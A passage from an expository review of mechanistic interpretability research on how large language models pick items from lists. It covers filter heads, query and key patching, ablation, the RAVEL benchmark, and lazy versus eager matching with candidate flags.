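Here $h_q$ is the state at the last token and $h_k$ is the state at the candidate. Each term pairs a direction $u_i$ on the query side with a direction $v_i$ on the key side, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pairing. One pair might respond to fruit and another to position. The experimenter can replace $h_q \cdot u_i$ with its value from the source prompt for selected pairs only. Sen Sharma and colleagues restricted this procedure to the filter heads and learned a mask over the pairs. The causality score, without averaging over positions, was 0.766 on objects and 0.752 on professions. The criterion therefore seems to occupy a small part of the query.

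Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, extend the decomposition to the matrices that determine what a head writes, and to MLP layers. They train their mask to reproduce the original model's predictions with as few directions as possible, whereas Sen Sharma and colleagues train theirs to change the answer. Ahmad and colleagues report that heads previously known for a single function, such as copying a name to the output, perform several overlapping functions along different directions.

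Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use features instead of singular vectors. They break the states at both positions into features that people can label, and compute how much each pair adds to the attention score. In one prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a second mention of "Aunt Sally". Part of the attention to "Sally" came from a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. The method explains each token's score separately, but attention weights also depend on the scores of competing tokens, and the researchers had to look for those effects by hand.

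Distributed alignment search looks for directions that carry a chosen attribute, usually in the residual stream. It changes the state $h$ in the destination run as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{destination}} + R^{T}(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{destination}})$$

The rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The formula replaces the part of the destination state that lies along those directions with the corresponding part of the source state. To find $R$, an optimiser adjusts the directions over many pairs of prompts until the patched model gives the answer that corresponds to the source value. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the directions for "kind" are good, copying the part of the state along them from "spoon" to "peach" would make the model treat the peach as a utensil that still has a peach's color.

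### RAVEL: changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether such directions isolate an attribute. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. In a typical trial, the model is given "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenter replaces the values along the supposed continent directions at "Paris" with those from a sentence about Tokyo. If the directions isolate continent, the model should now answer "Asia", while the same patch in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

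The Cause score is the share of trials in which the patch changes the attribute it should change. The Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The benchmark averages the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, an older open model from Meta. Some tests used entities absent from the training data, and others used new prompt wordings. The scores below are percentages.

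| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Learned mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, trained also for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. The neurons here are single entries of the vector. A patch that did nothing would score about 50, because its Cause score would be zero and its Isolation score perfect, so these scores are less impressive than they look. But the last two rows show that a method finds cleaner directions when its training penalises side effects.

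Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude changed together, although language and continent could be changed independently. Separation improved with depth, and the Isolation score for the country directions rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An experimenter who wants to change Sutherland's nationality without changing her profession would first have to check that the model represents the two separately, and at which layer.

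Each RAVEL question is about one entity, so the benchmark tests retrieval but not comparison. Its methods could still help with studying comparison, though this is an inference because the benchmark has no list-matching questions. If changing the profession directions at "Joan Sutherland" changed the answer to the profession question but not to the nationality question, this would be evidence that the model retrieves a specific value for the target and uses it.

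### Work since RAVEL

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for where a model represents an attribute. Earlier work usually patched the last token of a name, but the attribute is not always represented there. In HyperDAS, a second network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and selects the tokens and directions to patch. The method achieved the best results at the time on RAVEL with Llama3-8B.

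*SAEBench* (2025) includes RAVEL among its tests for sparse autoencoders, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses that version of RAVEL to select features tied to factual attributes. In *MIB*, a wider benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder features isolated the relevant variables no better than plain neurons did, and that distributed alignment search performed best.

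It has remained hard to beat. The new method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) trails it in all six RAVEL comparisons but leads the other published methods in five. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) replaces directions that apply throughout the model's internal space with directions specific to regions of that space. On RAVEL, this method beats sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, by 3 to 16 points.

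Some later benchmarks mix trials in which the answer should change with trials in which it should not. *PLOT* (2026) scores the two kinds separately, pointing out that a method that has found nothing can score well on a mixed benchmark if most trials call for no change. Separate scoring would also suit list matching, where a causality score measures only successful changes. Patches between prompts with different lists but the same criterion would show whether the answer stays the same when it should.

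### Where the inferences can fail

Self-repair, in which backup heads compensate for an intervention, makes negative results hard to interpret. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-and-uncle features in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads had been compensating by attending to "Sally" when earlier heads stopped.

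Positive results have a different weakness, because a patch can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Huang and colleagues therefore favour copying states from real prompts, since arbitrary numbers would usually correspond to no input. But copying part of a state from one prompt into another can still create an unrealistic combination. After query patching, for example, 79 heads carry the criterion "fruit" while the rest of the model processes a question about vehicles. Averaged queries and swapped keys depart further from normal processing, and Sen Sharma and colleagues do not report how far.

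If the patch only disrupted the model's processing, the model would be unlikely to pick the one fruit in a new list repeatedly. A more serious concern is that the patch may activate a route from query to answer that the model seldom uses otherwise. Ablation partly checks for this, because removing heads on an unused route should do little harm to ordinary answers. If ablation and query patching identify the same heads, the evidence that the model normally uses them is stronger than with either method alone.

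Optimisation brings a further risk, since training selects whichever heads best produce the desired effect. For example, when the search over singular directions covered all heads, it selected some directions in late layers that did more harm than good. Excluding layers from 52 onward raised the causality score from 0.627 to 0.811 on objects and from 0.420 to 0.773 on professions. Testing a mask on a kind of question not used in its training, as the researchers did with professions, is a better safeguard than testing it on more questions of the same kind.

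This problem becomes more serious as a method gains more freedom. A mask over heads can only select among queries that the model has computed. Distributed alignment search also learns the directions, and HyperDAS adds a network. Sun and colleagues warn that a powerful method may inject new information into the model instead of revealing what was there. For example, their network could succeed by comparing the attribute it is supposed to change with the one the prompt asks about, and intervening only when they match. To prevent this kind of shortcut, they mask the base prompt, which is the one that receives the patch.

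Mueller and colleagues observe that the choice of source prompt largely defines the task under study. If an experimenter replaces one of two names in a sentence with a random name, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different problem from producing the right name. In target matching, comparing prompts that differ only in the target could identify the components that carry its value, but would miss those that determine whether the model matches by profession or nationality.

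Even when the task is fixed, a search can return different components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in five small models and varied only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits, each a set of components and connections sufficient for the task. The circuits differed even when the tokens were equally common, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The tests were capable of detecting a difference, since they did so in small models trained to follow two rules with separate components.

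The 79 filter heads may likewise be one of several sets that would work. The masks for the six list tasks range from 21 heads for checking presence to 145 for finding the last match, but tasks with different masks may still use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit under the other conditions. For list tasks, this means testing the heads found with one question on another question.

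## The case that models match candidates when the answer is due

In programming, lazy evaluation means delaying a computation until its result is needed. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that Llama-70B filters lists lazily when the question comes after the items. The model selects an item only at the end of the prompt, where attention heads compare the category requested in the question with the category of each item. It doesn't sort the items into, say, fruits and non-fruits as it reads them.

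In the first of the three phases, the model works out what each item is (map) as it reads the list. It picks out the match (filter) and produces the answer (reduce) only at the end of the prompt.

If this is right, the map phase should not depend on the rest of the prompt, since a peach is a fruit regardless of the question. When the researchers replaced the items' vectors with vectors from a neutral text, the model still answered 96 percent of 512 questions correctly.

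### A query that finds the fruit

An invented example shows how attention could do the filtering. Suppose that a key has only two entries, one for being a fruit and one for being a vehicle. Peach has the key (1, 0), bus has (0, 1) and phone has (0, 0). The query for "fruit" is (4, 0), and the scores need no further scaling. Peach then scores 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4, and the other two items score 0. Softmax gives peach a weight of

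$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{0}+e^{0}} = \frac{54.6}{56.6} \approx 0.965$$

If the query changes to (0, 4), for "vehicle", the bus gets that weight instead:

| Item | Key | Weight with query (4, 0) | Weight with query (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach | (1, 0) | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Bus | (0, 1) | 1.8% | 96.5% |
| Phone | (0, 0) | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The keys are the same in both columns. A model that works this way can process a list once, before the question appears, and still find the items that answer it.

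### What the copied query carries

The 79 filter heads for object questions make up about 1.5 percent of the heads in Llama-70B. The 40 with individually reported effects lie between layers 28 and 50 of the model's 80. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the queries of all 79 heads from one prompt to another, the transferred answer ranked first in 86.3 percent of trials. Its logit rose by about 9, which multiplies its weight by more than 8,000 before softmax normalization.

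This score, like most in the study, comes from a single random sample of 512 trials. Sampling error alone could move it by about three percentage points either way, which is small compared with the effect.

The causality score stayed close to 0.8 even when the researchers used seven distractors, which suggests that the patch does more than erase the old criterion. If it only stopped the model from choosing the vehicle, the model would pick among the remaining items at random. It would choose the fruit about one time in four in a list of five, and with seven items remaining, the score would be about 0.14. The invented example suggests why a longer list has little effect. With seven distractors that all score 0, the peach still gets 54.6 / 61.6, or 89 percent, of the weight.

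Another possible explanation is that a query directs a head to a certain position in the prompt. Llama-70B adds positional information to each query after computing it, and the researchers copied the queries before that step. A copied query therefore gets the positional information of its new prompt, though it can still carry traces of the source answer's place in the list.

Some source lists contained no fruit, to test whether the query carries a particular fruit instead of the criterion. With queries from those prompts, the transferred answer still ranked first in 410 of 512 trials (80 percent). Those lists had no fruit that could have supplied the match, so the query must have used information from the question.

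This control does not show how precise the criterion is. A query for "food" or "something that grows" would also select a peach from a list whose other items are a binder, a watch, a scooter and a phone. Distinguishing these queries from one for "fruit" would require lists that also include bread or a fern.

Changing only the filter heads' queries produces the new choice, so the selection must take place in those heads or after them. The heads can't just be reading a selection that earlier layers made, because in the patched run those layers processed a question about vehicles, and nothing in that question would lead them to single out the peach.

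### What the keys contribute

A match depends on the key as well as the query, and Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the key's role with the key swap. In the invented example, the phone gets the peach's key of (1, 0) and therefore 96.5 percent of the attention weight. The head then collects the phone's information, even though a phone is not a fruit.

Llama-70B behaved this way in 78 percent of trials, compared with about 20 percent expected from choosing at random among five items. The logit of the wrongly keyed item rose by 8.26 on average.

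This result counts against the idea that the copied query just makes the model more likely to name a fruit, because then "Peach" should have won wherever its key went. It also shows that a head can select one item's key and pass on another item's content, so selecting and fetching are separable. However, the swap moves the whole key, including anything it may contain besides the item's category. The category's role is inferred from the earlier tests, in which queries for a category found new members of that category.

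When an item's name has several tokens, such as "Slow cooker", the model has to combine them before it can represent what kind of thing the item is. The swap used only single-token items, so it doesn't show where the heads would read the combined result.

### Whether the model needs these heads

The ablation results make it unlikely that these patches merely activated a route the model seldom uses. Without ablation, Llama-70B answered all the object questions correctly. When the 79 filter heads were blocked from bringing in information about the list, it answered 22.5 percent correctly, about what guessing would give on lists of four or five items. When 79 random heads were blocked in the same way, it answered 99.6 percent correctly.

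The researchers located a separate set of heads for each of their six tasks and repeated the test:

| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose a lettered option | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| First match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check presence | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

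With the heads ablated, the model scores only 0.4 percent on lettered options. A model that had lost only the ability to tell which item matched should still name the right letter about one time in six on a list of six. The ablation must therefore have had some other effect too, such as making the model favor wrong letters or stop answering with letters. This means the drop on that task overstates how much the heads contribute to matching alone.

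Performance on counting and checking for presence hardly dropped. For those two tasks, either the model finds the matches in another way or the search for heads missed the important ones. The case for lazy filtering therefore applies to choosing an item, but not to every question about a list.

Fewer heads had to be removed here than in a similar test on a model that writes code, reported in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026). In that test, 122 heads could carry the description of the next step almost unaided, yet blocking them left performance largely intact. Performance didn't fall sharply until the researchers blocked 250. Backup heads seem to compensate much less when a model chooses an item from a list.

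### Comparison with known types of head

Researchers had described several specialized types of attention head before this study, and the filter heads might have been one of them under a new name. Sen Sharma and colleagues compared them with three:

- **Function-vector heads** carry a task that a few worked examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word.
- **Concept-induction heads** copy a whole word or concept, even when it consists of several tokens.
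- **Token-induction heads** copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In an example from Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, a model that has read "Anna Oslo" completes a later "Anna" with "Oslo".

They took 79 heads of each type and put them through the same tests:

| Type of head | Causality score | Change in logit of transferred answer | Accuracy after ablation |
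|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.863 | +9.03 | 22.5% |
| Function-vector | 0.002 | −2.13 | 88.3% |
| Concept-induction | 0.080 | +5.23 | 98.2% |
| Token-induction | 0.000 | −3.23 | – |
| Random | 0.000 | −0.96 | 99.6% |

Only seven of the filter heads are also function-vector heads, and only one is also a concept-induction head, so the filter heads are largely a different set. Token induction could hardly explain the results, because the word "fruit" doesn't appear in the list for a head to match.

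The causality scores favor the filter heads, however, because the search selected them for doing well on this measure. The test also replaces queries, while function-vector heads are known mainly for their outputs. The ablation column is a fairer comparison. Removing the function-vector heads lowers performance by 12 points, perhaps because they carry information about what form the answer should take, while removing the filter heads lowers it by 77. Function-vector heads are also a better control than random heads because they are concentrated in the same middle layers as the filter heads, so general damage to those layers would not explain the difference.

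The concept-induction heads raised the transferred answer's logit more than half as much as the filter heads did, but that answer seldom became the top candidate. A logit can rise along with its competitors' logits, so a rise alone is weak evidence that a head selects a candidate.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) provide independent evidence that a few heads are important for finding things by meaning, in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They studied six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, using long texts in which the relevant sentence shared few or no words with the question. In one example, the model has to answer "Yuki" from a sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower.

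The researchers scored each head by how much it added to the right answer from the relevant sentence, compared with the rest of the text. They then replaced the queries of the top-scoring heads with average ones. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to 50 heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero, while doing it to random heads made little difference. The model could still name the country a city belongs to and do simple sums, so it had not broken down altogether.

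This fits the idea that queries formed late in the prompt determine what the model retrieves. But substituting an average query removes everything specific to the prompt, so the experiment can't show that the lost information was a criterion. In several of these models, the heads are also near the final layers, whereas the filter heads in Llama-70B are in the middle layers. The heads near the final layers may therefore perform a later step.

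### Adding two criteria

If a query is a direction that represents a criterion, adding two queries should combine their criteria. Sen Sharma and colleagues added the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle" and copied the sum into a prompt that asked for something else. Each list contained one item that was either a fruit or a vehicle. The model ranked that item first in 334 of 512 trials (65.2 percent).

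Both queries seem to have contributed. If one had always overridden the other, and the qualifying item was a fruit in half of the trials and a vehicle in the rest, the sum would have worked in only about half of the trials in which a single query works, or 43 percent of all trials, plus some lucky guesses.

The researchers conclude that adding the queries produces "fruit or vehicle". The invented example shows why their lists can't establish this. The sum of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (4, 4), which gives peach and bus a score of 4 each. They share the weight almost equally, as "or" would require. But now add an item that meets both criteria, with the key (1, 1). The giant peach that carries the hero of Roald Dahl's novel across the Atlantic would qualify. Its score is 8:

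| Item | Key | Score with query (4, 4) | Weight without the giant peach | Weight with the giant peach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach | (1, 0) | 4 | 49.5% | 1.8% |
| Bus | (0, 1) | 4 | 49.5% | 1.8% |
| Phone | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| Giant peach | (1, 1) | 8 | – | 96.4% |

Under "or", a peach, a bus and a giant peach are equally good answers. Under the summed query, the giant peach gets more than 50 times the weight of either of the others. The reason is that softmax uses exponentials, so adding queries multiplies their effects:

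$$e^{(q_1+q_2)\cdot k} = e^{q_1\cdot k}\times e^{q_2\cdot k}$$

A different choice of numbers would not help. For a query (*a*, *b*) to rank both peach and bus above phone, *a* and *b* must both be positive, so *a* + *b* is larger than either. A single head could treat all three items alike only if the key of an item that met both criteria were not the sum of the two separate keys. Several heads acting together might also manage it.

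Professions would make a more natural test than fruits and vehicles, because many people have had two. One could add the queries for "actor" and "politician" and copy the sum into a question about footballers, with Meryl Streep, Angela Merkel, Ronald Reagan and Neymar as the options. If the sum means "or", the model should choose Streep and Merkel about as often as Reagan. If it works as in the example, the model should nearly always choose Reagan. Without Reagan, both accounts predict Streep or Merkel, and none of the published lists included an option that met both criteria. The 65 percent therefore shows that two criteria can operate together, but not how they combine logically.

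### A classifier that needs no training

Sen Sharma and colleagues also used the strongest filter head, in layer 35, to sort objects into categories. They collected its query from one prompt for each category, such as "animal" or "vehicle". To classify an object, they turned its vector *h* into a key with the head's own key matrix $W_K$ and chose the category whose query gave the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\text{category}} \left(q_{\text{category}} \cdot W_K h\right)$$

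In the invented example, the peach's key scores 4 with the query for "fruit" and 0 with the query for "vehicle", so the classifier would label it a fruit. The real test had 238 objects in 16 categories, so random guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. The researchers report strong accuracy and compare the method with one that uses the model's output vectors for the category names.

This classifier is less likely than an ordinary probe to pick up information that the model never uses, because both the queries and the key matrix come from the model. It also tests finer distinctions than a single patching trial, since the vector for a peach has to fit "fruit" better than 15 alternatives. However, the classifier compares several queries on one item, while the head normally compares several items under one query. If the query vector for "vehicle" were much longer than the others,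 the classifier could label too many things as vehicles, even though the head would still find the bus in a list.

The same 79 heads can pick out false statements. When the researchers appended a question about which sentences in a passage were false, the heads attended most to the last tokens of the false ones, such as a claim that Christopher Nolan directed *E.T.* This makes sense because the model can't determine whether a sentence is false until it has processed the end. The researchers didn't intervene on this attention to test whether the model relied on it.

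### From a named criterion to a target

Nearly all of these prompts name the criterion, whereas the peach question does not. The filter heads could still do the matching for that question if the model first worked out "fruit" from "peach", but the experiments don't show that this happens.

The closest case in Llama-70B is the odd-one-out question, where the filter heads attended to the odd item. But Gema and colleagues point out that two heads can attend to the same word and write different things to the residual stream, so an attention pattern is weak evidence without an intervention.

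No one appears to have published a patching study of target matching in a pretrained text model. Cheng and colleagues came closest, using a small model that combines a simple form of memory with attention. They started with a version that could retrieve a label only when its cue word was repeated, as in the "Anna Oslo" example. They then retrained only the cue words' input vectors. Afterwards, when given "pleasant", the model retrieved the label that had followed "wonderful", a word of the same category, even though "pleasant" had not appeared earlier in the prompt.

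To find where the new ability lay, Cheng and colleagues copied parts of the retrained model's processing into the original:

| Copied into the original model | Accuracy on category matching |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1% |
| Values | 36.1% |
| Keys | 50.6% |
| Query | 62.0% |
| Query and keys | 100% |

So attention can match an example to another member of its category, and the match depends on queries and keys together, as in the filter heads. But the small model may not use a criterion. Retraining could simply have given words of the same category similar vectors in the attention heads, and that similarity would be enough to match "pleasant" to "wonderful". Consistent with this, the retrained model became worse at finding an exact repetition when other words of the same category had conflicting labels, while words from other categories did not have this effect.

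Separating these possibilities would require an experiment on a large model. Researchers could copy the filter heads' queries from the peach question into a prompt that says "Find the vehicle" and check whether the model picks the fruit instead. If it did, that would show that the heads handle both kinds of question in a common format. The query might still carry "peach" rather than "fruit", though, because either would favor a plum over a watch.

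Removing every fruit from the source list, the control used with a named criterion, does not work here because the peach remains in the question. The experimenter would instead need to keep the target and change the attribute. In the earlier illustration, a query from the question about Joan Sutherland's profession should lead the model to singers, and one from the question about her nationality should lead it to Australians. Neither should lead it to Margot Fonteyn, who resembles Sutherland but shares neither attribute. Ablating the heads should also impair target matching much more than ablating random heads from the same layers.

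Even then, the account would need something to keep the model from answering "peach", because a peach is itself a fruit. In the invented example, suppose that "peach" is in the question, that the list contains "plum", "bus" and "phone", and that "peach" and "plum" both have the key (1, 0). The query (4, 0) then gives "peach" and "plum" 49 percent of the weight each. To choose "plum", the model would need information about which words belong to the list, or a later step that discards the target.

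The model would also have to identify a peach as a fruit and move that result to the last token early enough for the filter heads to use it. The strongest filter head is in layer 35, and the last of the 40 heads with reported effects is in layer 50. If "fruit" reached the last token only in layer 55, these heads could not use it, and some other component would have to make the match.

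## The case that models mark candidates while reading

The opposite of lazy evaluation in programming is eager evaluation, which computes a result as soon as its inputs are available. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that Llama-70B filters lists eagerly when the question comes first. The same words can come in two orders:

> Options: Plum, Bus, Phone. Find the fruit. Answer:

> Find the fruit. Options: Plum, Bus, Phone. Answer:

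Only the second prompt lets the model test the plum while reading it and store the result there as a match flag. At the final colon, the model then only has to find the flagged item.

Accuracy shows no sign of a difference. Llama-70B scores the same in either order, and the three smaller models stayed between 98.4 and 99.6 percent. Scores this close to 100 percent leave little room for either strategy to show an advantage.

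### Copying queries between question-first prompts

The filter heads' queries, which reliably change the answer when the question comes last, have almost no effect when it comes first. For Llama-70B, Sen Sharma and colleagues describe the causality score between two question-first prompts as near zero. For Gemma-27B, they give scores for all four combinations of orders:

| Source of the query | Into a question-last prompt | Into a question-first prompt |
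|---|---|---|
| Question-last prompt | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question-first prompt | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The top row shows that the same kind of query loses half its effect in a question-first prompt. Something in that prompt seems to pull the answer back towards the original item, as a match flag would. Separately, the left column shows that queries from question-first prompts do poorly even in question-last prompts, where no flags can counteract them. The model apparently puts less of the criterion into these queries when the question comes before the list.

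These scores might instead mean that different heads do the late matching when the question comes first, since the researchers located the filter heads using question-last prompts. A broader patch makes this less likely. It copies the whole residual stream at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, so it includes what every head has contributed there up to that layer. In question-last prompts, patching layers 30 to 55 of Llama-70B made the transferred answer rank first in about 70 percent of trials. In question-first prompts, the same patches raised the transferred answer's score, but the destination prompt's own answer still ranked higher.

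### Removing the flags

If the verdicts are in the candidates' states, replacing those states with neutral ones should hurt. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that it did, but only with the question first:

| Position of the question | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|
| Before the list | 46.09% |
| After the list | 96.06% |

The second row is the control, and it shows little general damage.

However, the control can't rule out that a question placed first affects the candidates in some way other than marking them. It might lead the model to represent the relevant attribute more strongly. This is plausible because, in a related experiment, the causality score for nationality questions rose from 0.504 to 0.625 when the researchers put an instruction to recall people's nationalities before a list of names. Neutral states would lack such a boost, so accuracy could fall even if the model had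 never marked any candidates.

### The flag transplant

Sen Sharma and colleagues regard their next experiment as the most decisive. Instead of removing the flag, they put it on the wrong item. An example from their conference slides uses the list Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife, with one prompt that asks for the vehicle and another that asks for the fruit. With the vehicle question as the destination prompt, the procedure is as follows:

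1. Run the list with the question "Which one is an animal?" and save the states at "Monkey" in every layer. Monkey is the right answer to that question, so its states should include a flag.
2. For each of the other four items, run the list with a question to which that item is a wrong answer, and save its states. The states for Watch, for example, come from a question about furniture.
3. Run the vehicle prompt, and replace the states of all five items with the saved ones.
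4. In the same run, copy the states of the last two tokens from the fruit prompt at a single layer. Repeat the run for each layer in turn.

The second step ensures that only one item has a flag. If Truck kept its own states, it would still have the flag it received from the vehicle question. Watch, Peach and Knife have no flag, because they are wrong answers to that question. The step replaces their states too, so that all five items are treated the same way, with states from other prompts.

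Replacing the items in every layer matters too. *Represented but misread* (2026), which copies states between a base model and its fine-tuned version, points out that when a text is patched at only one middle layer, later positions have already used the original states in the layers below. A patch that has no effect therefore doesn't show that those states are irrelevant.

The model consistently chose Monkey, which is neither a vehicle nor a fruit, when the fourth step used early or middle layers. Truck had the highest score in the early layers without the transplant, but Truck and Monkey almost exchanged places with it. The transplant made hardly any difference when the question came after the list.

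### What the transplant rules out

General damage can't explain this result. All five items received states from other prompts, so damage alone should have produced scattered errors. A stronger representation of the relevant attribute can't explain it either. The animal question might make Monkey's state represent "animal" more strongly, but that wouldn't lead the model to choose Monkey when asked for a vehicle.

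A subtler possibility is that Monkey's state contains two facts, "this is an animal" and "the question asks for an animal", but no verdict. The final token would then have to notice that they agree. A single attention head could not do this in general. If we ignore normalization and positional information, the head's score for an item is a weighted sum of the entries in the item's state. If the two facts make separate contributions to that sum, the scores must satisfy

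$$s(\text{animal}, \text{animal?}) + s(\text{tool}, \text{tool?}) = s(\text{animal}, \text{tool?}) + s(\text{tool}, \text{animal?})$$

where the first entry is what the item is and the second is what the question asked for. Both sides add up the same four contributions, so the two matches cannot both score higher than the two mismatches. Some component must combine the facts before the head can use them, and the natural place is the candidate's own position. That would be a match flag.

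The flag also seems to be fairly general, since a verdict on "Is it an animal?" can determine the answer to a question about vehicles. But the experiment moves whole states, so it doesn't show which directions in them carry the flag. The subspace methods tested on RAVEL could help identify them. A researcher could learn directions that separate right from wrong answers on questions about animals and tools, then transplant only those directions in a question about fruit.

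### Both routes at once

An accuracy of 46 percent without flags is too high for guessing. If each list had five items and the model solved a share *p* of the questions by another route and guessed on the rest, then

$$0.46 = p + \frac{1-p}{5}$$

which gives a *p* of about one third. Late matching is the obvious candidate. When the researchers copied queries from question-first prompts into question-last prompts, Llama-70B ranked the transferred answer first in 39.8 percent of trials. The queries therefore carry some of the criterion even when the model has had the chance to mark every candidate. For Gemma-27B, the corresponding score of 0.190 is much weaker evidence. A patch that only erased the old criterion, and left the model to pick among the other items at random, could do about as well.

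A model can carry a criterion without using it, though, and the 39.8 percent comes from prompts without flags. Gemma's score of 0.412 in the other direction is more informative, because a strong query changed the answer in a question-first prompt despite the flags. The route from query to answer therefore still works in such prompts. Researchers could test how much the model normally relies on this route by removing the flags and ablating the filter heads together. If accuracy fell from 46 percent to about 20, late matching would account for the remaining successes.

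It might not account for all of them. The replacement covers the candidates' tokens but not the comma or line break after each one. The model could test an item again at that position, where the question and the neutral state are available, and store a new result there. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), who found heads that attend to the line break after the correct option in question-first multiple-choice prompts.

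The transplant suggests that the flag can outweigh late matching, because the model favored Monkey even though late matching by the destination question and a fresh test at the comma would both favor Truck. Sen Sharma and colleagues write that models select between strategies depending on the information available. Their results fit a simpler description equally well, in which the flag and late matching always contribute and the flag usually contributes more.

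### Evidence from other question formats

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues against flags as the main mechanism. Its author looked for the heads in Llama 3 models that contribute most directly to the right answer, and found nearly the same heads whether the question came before or after the options. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 98.6 percent of a set of science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8 percent with it last. The model can't flag the right option while reading the list if the question comes last, so the author infers that it mainly uses something else in both orders.

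The inference is weaker than it looks, because the measure identifies heads that write the answer. The same heads could fetch a flagged item in one order and an item filter heads selected in the other. The author acknowledges that a flag-based circuit might use the same heads or work through indirect effects. This analysis would not detect either possibility.

The post also points out that eager filtering is possible only when the model can judge each candidate by itself, as it can with "Find the fruit". If the question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't mark the first hand before it has processed the second. The river questions have the same structure.

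Order can also affect accuracy when the late comparison is harder. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models of up to nine billion parameters on reading comprehension, moving the passage rather than the question. Average accuracy was 69.3 percent with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5 percent with the passage after them. The second figure was close to their accuracy with no passage. Encoder models, in which every token can attend to the whole prompt, showed almost no gap.

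Ok and Lee then copied the options' states from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage, which requires no intervention, raised it by 8.2 points. In the reverse experiment, they kept the passage first but prevented the options from attending to it. Accuracy fell to 42.5 percent, well below the passage-last score, so the intervention probably also hurt accuracy in some other way.

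These results show that option states computed after the passage contain something useful for choosing an answer. This could be a verdict on each option or just relevant details from the passage, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two. The results also suggest why order didn't affect accuracy on the object questions. Finding a fruit among vehicles requires one simple match, which a model can leave until the end. Checking four statements against a 300-word passage is harder to do in one step, so working on each option early helps more.

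### Putting the target before the list

The order of target and list should matter in the same way for the peach question, though this is an inference from prompts that name the criterion. If "peach" comes first, the model could retrieve "fruit" at that word and test each candidate as it reads the list.

A transplant could show whether it does. The destination prompt might be:

> Which of these is the same kind of thing as a bus? Options: Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife.

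The states for Monkey would come from a prompt with "dog" in place of "bus", and those for each other item from a prompt whose target it doesn't match. The two accounts make these predictions for prompts with the target first:

| Intervention | If the model matches late | If it relies on flags |
|---|---|---|
| Replace candidates' states with neutral ones | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy drops sharply |
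| Transplant a flag to Monkey | Truck | Monkey |
| Copy filter-head queries from another target-first prompt | Transferred answer | Original answer |

When the target comes last, the model cannot flag candidates as it reads them, so the first two interventions should have little effect. If they have a large effect, the experimenter should suspect that they damaged the model.

If the model matches items by overall similarity, it could compare the candidates with the target at the end, or store each candidate's resemblance to the target while reading. In the second case, Monkey's transplanted state might record that a monkey is much like a dog, not that both are animals, and the model would still choose Monkey.

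The Sutherland question could help here if the experimenter split it:

> This question is about Joan Sutherland. Options: Margot Fonteyn, Neil Armstrong, Shane Warne, Bob Marley. Who has the same profession as her?

While processing the names, the model could store how much each person resembles Sutherland. It couldn't yet mark each person as a match or non-match, because the prompt hasn't specified profession or nationality. If neutral states sharply reduced accuracy on this prompt, the model would have to rely on stored resemblance or on separate marks for several attributes. Transplants could then test whether the same stored information favors Marley when the question ends with "profession" and Warne when it ends with "nationality".

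A negative result with the target first would be harder to interpret. When the prompt uses the word "fruit", that word is available to the candidates from the first layer. When it contains "peach" instead, the model must first work out that a peach is a fruit, so any flag would form in later layers. That might be too late for the final token to use it, and the model would then have to match late even though the target came first.

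## The case that models choose by overall similarity

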